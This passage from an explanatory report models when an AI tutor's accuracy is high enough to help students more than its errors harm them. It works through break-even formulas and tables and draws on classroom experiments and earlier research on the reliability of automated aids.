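These causes can also reinforce one another. A student who has received several wrong hints may use a tutor less, and one who has stopped making an effort is less likely to notice a wrong answer. If a trial reports only low use and low scores, either could have happened.

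In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the study. Nobody can compare learning before and after the change, because every Gemini class switched at the same time and students took only one test at the end.

Researchers could learn more from the Tennessee records, which link Khanmigo messages to what each student did next. They could mark a sample of Khanmigo's replies as right or wrong, then compare how students did on later problems, and whether they kept using the tutor, after right and wrong replies. Because tutors make more mistakes on harder problems, the comparison would have to be between students working on the same problem. It would not be a randomised test, but it would avoid giving students wrong answers on purpose.

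## How accurate help must be to do more good than harm

Whether students are better off using an AI tutor depends on how often it makes errors, how much they gain from a correct reply, how often they catch a wrong one, and how much they lose when they believe it. A simple calculation can combine these factors, but only as an illustration, because no experiment has measured all of them for one tutor.

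### The basic calculation

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the share of the tutor's replies that are correct
- g, what a student gains from a correct reply
- d, the chance that the student catches a wrong reply
- h, what the student loses by accepting a wrong reply

The average effect of one reply is then:

Net effect = p × g − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × h

The tutor breaks even when the gains equal the losses. Setting the net effect to zero and solving for p gives:

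Break-even accuracy = (1 − d) × h ÷ (g + (1 − d) × h)

Suppose accepting an error sets a student back as much as a correct reply helps them, and students catch 15% of errors, the share that learners reported to Li's statistics chatbot. The break-even accuracy is then 0.85 ÷ 1.85, or about 46%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Loss from an accepted error | Errors caught | Break-even accuracy |
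|---|---|---|
| Same as the gain from a correct reply | 15% | 46% |
| Three times the gain | 15% | 72% |
| Same as the gain | 60% | 29% |

A tutor that is right 60% of the time would help students in the first and last rows and harm them in the middle row. So the same tutor could be worth using for vocabulary practice, where a mistake affects only one word, but not for a concept that the rest of the course depends on.

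Nobody knows the true ratio of h, the harm from an accepted error, to g, the gain from a correct reply, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for errors to cancel out the help. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does a similar calculation for AI at work. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For tutors, the break-even ratio is p ÷ ((1 − p) × (1 − d)), where p is the share of replies that are correct and d is the share of errors caught. At the 93% accuracy found in Munich, with 15% of errors caught, an accepted error would have to do about 16 times as much harm as a correct reply does good before the errors outweighed the help. For a chatbot that is wrong half the time, as GPT Base was in Turkey, the ratio would be only about 1.2 if the same share of errors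 were caught.

### Caught errors and lost effort

Two more terms make the calculation more realistic. Students may learn something from catching an error, so let c be that gain. They may also think less because help is available, so let k be the cost of that lost effort, averaged over all replies, right and wrong:

Net effect = p × g + (1 − p) × d × c − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × h − k

Learning from caught errors lowers the break-even accuracy only slightly if students catch few of them. If catching an error teaches half as much as a correct reply, the break-even accuracy in the first row of the table falls only from 46% to 44%. In the last row, where students catch 60% of errors, it falls from 29% to 9%. If they caught more than two thirds, they would gain on balance even from a tutor that was never right. That would fit the gains from wrong feedback in the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues.

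Lost effort has a much larger effect. The next table again assumes that students catch 15% of errors and leaves out any gain from catching them.

| Cost of lost effort, as a share of g | Break-even if h = g | Break-even if h = 3g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 72% |
| 30% | 62% | 80% |
| 60% | 78% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 120% | Never | Never |

When every reply is correct, the formula reduces to g − k, so even a perfect tutor leaves students worse off if they lose more from thinking less than they gain from the replies. The Turkish regression is weak evidence of this, and the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5 had the correct solutions, are better evidence.

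Other trials give different values of k. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes one in which software engineers learning a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, with 211 people and a supervised test, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. k probably depends more on what students ask for than on the tutor's accuracy, but this trial doesn't prove it because participants chose how to use the assistant.

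More accurate help may even do more harm. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) mathematically models someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much more to find out for themselves. Better advice can lead to worse final decisions, because it gives the person a reason to stop looking before the advice is good enough to replace what they would have found. The person in the model is perfectly rational, so this doesn't depend on laziness. A student whose AI tutor is usually right has a similar reason to stop reading the textbook.

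### Students catch fewer errors from a better tutor

The basic formula treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as p rises. In Lijo's model, a person checks the AI's work only as long as checking seems worth the time. As the AI improves, they check less, and the number of errors they miss stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile. A better AI reduces errors in the finished work only beyond that point.

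Students could lose much of the benefit of a more accurate tutor if they become less likely to catch its errors. For example, if a tutor improves from 70% to 90% accuracy but students go from catching 60% of its errors to catching 15%, the error rate falls by two thirds, while the share of replies that mislead them falls only from 12% to 8.5%.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which had to check nine figures in briefs that another AI had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it had the true rate. The test provides no direct evidence about people. The model also implies that trusting an AI ten times too much causes about five times as much loss as trusting it ten times too little.

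Students also catch fewer errors on hard questions, where AI tutors make more of them. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave 318 university students a short course in either Python or game theory, and let two thirds of them use GPT-4o for everything except the exam. GPT-4o was almost always right in Python. In game theory it did well on easy problems and much worse on medium and hard ones. Students often corrected its wrong answers on the easy problems, usually after it had given them the right answer in a later reply. They rarely corrected its wrong answers on the hard problems, and almost never by themselves.

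A tutor's average accuracy can hide how little its help is worth on hard questions. Suppose a tutor is right on 95% of easy questions, where students catch 60% of its errors, and on 50% of hard ones, where they catch 5%. If g equals h, the break-even accuracy is 29% for the easy questions and 49% for the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the tutor's overall accuracy is about 72%, well above both break-even points, but its help on hard questions has almost no net benefit.

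Yi and colleagues also found that students sometimes rejected GPT-4o's correct answers, again mostly on the harder problems, which reduces the gain from correct replies. Students who corrected its errors scored higher on the exam than the group without GPT-4o. But students were not assigned to correct errors, and those with more prior knowledge were more likely to question the AI, so this is only weak evidence that catching errors helps students learn. Newer models do better on the same game theory problems, which leaves students fewer errors to catch.

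### A student who scores higher than the AI

A correct reply helps a student less if they would probably have answered correctly alone. Suppose a student gets 80% of questions right without help. Copying a correct reply raises their expected score on a question by 20 points, while copying a wrong one lowers it by 80. With g = 20, h = 80 and no errors caught, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of 80%. In general, a student who copies every reply gets the AI's score, so copying raises their score only if the AI is more accurate than they are.

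*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how people accept advice. Accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. The practice marks in Turkey roughly fit this. Students working alone earned 28 marks out of 100, and the regression in that study estimates that GPT Base raised practice marks as long as its accuracy was above about 19%.

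*Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) reports a small German experiment that tested both situations. Master's students in two courses, visual data analysis and computer vision, answered multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options to mark true or false, worth a point each. Some students answered alone twice. Others saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations on their first attempt, then answered the same questions without them after a break.

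| Average score | Visual data analysis | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Students alone, first attempt | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| Students shown GPT-4o's answers, first attempt | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Students alone, second attempt | 80.7% | 91.8% |
| Students who had seen the answers, second attempt | 83.5% | 89.9% |

Students who saw GPT-4o's answers scored higher than students working alone in data analysis, where GPT-4o beat the students, and lower in computer vision, where it didn't. In both courses, their scores fell between GPT-4o's and those of the students working alone, as they would if they followed some of its answers and not others. A third group answered first alone and then with GPT-4o. On the second attempt, seven of the 11 data analysis students improved and two got worse, while none of the nine computer vision students improved and two got worse.

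The groups had only 9 to 16 students each, and most of the differences were not significant. The computer vision students who saw GPT-4o's answers may have been weaker to begin with. The researchers also included questions they knew GPT-4o got wrong, so its scores don't show how accurate it is in either subject. The first attempt gives only a practice score. Both gaps were smaller on the second attempt, which is closer to an unaided test but repeated the same questions after a break of about an hour.

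Stamatakis and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.2 on 70 data analysis questions. Without the course slides, it judged 85 to 89% of the options correctly, depending on how they worded the instructions. With the slides, it judged 94 to 96% correctly. It got all four options right on 50 to 66% of the questions without the slides and on 81 to 87% with them. The tutor is therefore much less accurate for a student who needs the whole answer than for a student who wants to check a single statement, and its accuracy can be compared with a break-even figure only if both are measured per option or both per question. Mistral-7B, a small model that a university could run on its own computers, did worse with the slides than without them.

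### Explanations that are partly right

The formula also treats every reply as either right or wrong. The main experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested cases in between. Its 200 participants looked at jagged line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, based on whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight was meant to show which part of the line the AI had used. The rest of the line had similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlight to work out the rule. They practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's decision after each guess, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback.

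Some people saw highlights that always covered exactly the right stretch. For others, the researchers shifted each highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. These percentages are the accuracy of each explanation, not the share of explanations that were correct.

| Highlight in the right place | Decisions predicted correctly | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
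| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. During practice, only the group with fully correct highlights scored clearly above that. In the test, the 85% group also did better than guessing, and the gap between it and the fully correct group could be due to chance. The 70% and 55% groups learned almost nothing, yet about 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the fully correct group.

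In the formula, equal increases in accuracy add equal benefit. But here, going from 55% to 70% made no real difference, while going from 70% to 85% added about 8 points. A beginner who has to work out a rule from a mostly correct explanation may learn very little, so estimates of p for a tutor should probably count such explanations as wrong.

The experiment can't show the break-even accuracy, because no group went without explanations. Participants also had no textbook or earlier knowledge to check the highlights against, and few students depend on a tutor that much.

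### The 70% rule for automated aids

Long before chatbots, engineers asked how reliable alarms and warning systems must be to do more good than harm. In the best-known answer, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an automated aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

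Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked this for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a system that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to put on more controllers' screens. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because they had no suitable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, not only its statistical significance. They estimated the threshold at 65% accuracy, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%.

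Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from one research group and used very similar flying tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point between help and harm to estimate. Aids of nearly equal reliability also had opposite effects. One that was 67% reliable greatly improved performance in a visual search task, while one that was 64% reliable worsened drone operators' performance.

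Later experiments don't settle the matter. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and report that the two more reliable ones improved people's judgements. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looking for faults worked faster and more accurately when an AI that was only 70% reliable showed them where it had found a problem, but the comparison was with an AI that didn't show this, not with unaided work.

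The 70% figure is a poor guide to tutors for two other reasons. It measures performance while people are using the aid, which corresponds to a student's score while practicing with a tutor. Many of the aids also only had to detect whether something was present, which a coin toss gets right half the time. Solving 70% of open-ended algebra problems is much harder, and a beginner who could solve 20% alone might gain a lot from a tutor that can do it.

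### Errors that spread, repeat or get corrected

Ideas in a course build on one another, but the formula counts each reply separately. Liu and colleagues point out that children who struggle with fractions tend to have more difficulty with maths later. If an accepted error about fractions also did the same harm in each of three later topics, h would be four times g, and the break-even accuracy with 15% of errors caught would rise from 46% to 77%. But a correct explanation of fractions also helps with later topics, which raises g. Break-even accuracy goes up only if wrong ideas affect later topics more than right ones do, and none of the experiments described here measured that.

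An average error rate also doesn't show whether students get different errors or the same one. If a tutor makes one mistake in 14 replies, each student in a class might get a different wrong reply, or they might all get the same one, as more than 30 students did with the children variable in Munich. In the German data analysis course, students who saw GPT-4o's answers agreed with it on 88% of the options, compared with 65% for students working alone. Students who share an error can't catch it by comparing answers, but a teacher who sees the same wrong answer 30 times is likely to notice and can correct it for everyone at once.

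Later teaching should reduce the harm from a tutor's errors, but it doesn't necessarily make the tutor more worthwhile. If a teacher corrects half of the accepted errors, h halves and the break-even accuracy in the first example drops from 46% to 30%. But the same lesson will also teach the point to students who never used the tutor, which reduces the benefit of the tutor's correct replies. If g halves too, the break-even accuracy goes back to 46%. If lost effort also reduces learning by 30% of the original g, and the lesson doesn't make up for that loss, later teaching raises the break-even accuracy from 62% to 78%, because students have given up the same amount of practice for a smaller gain.
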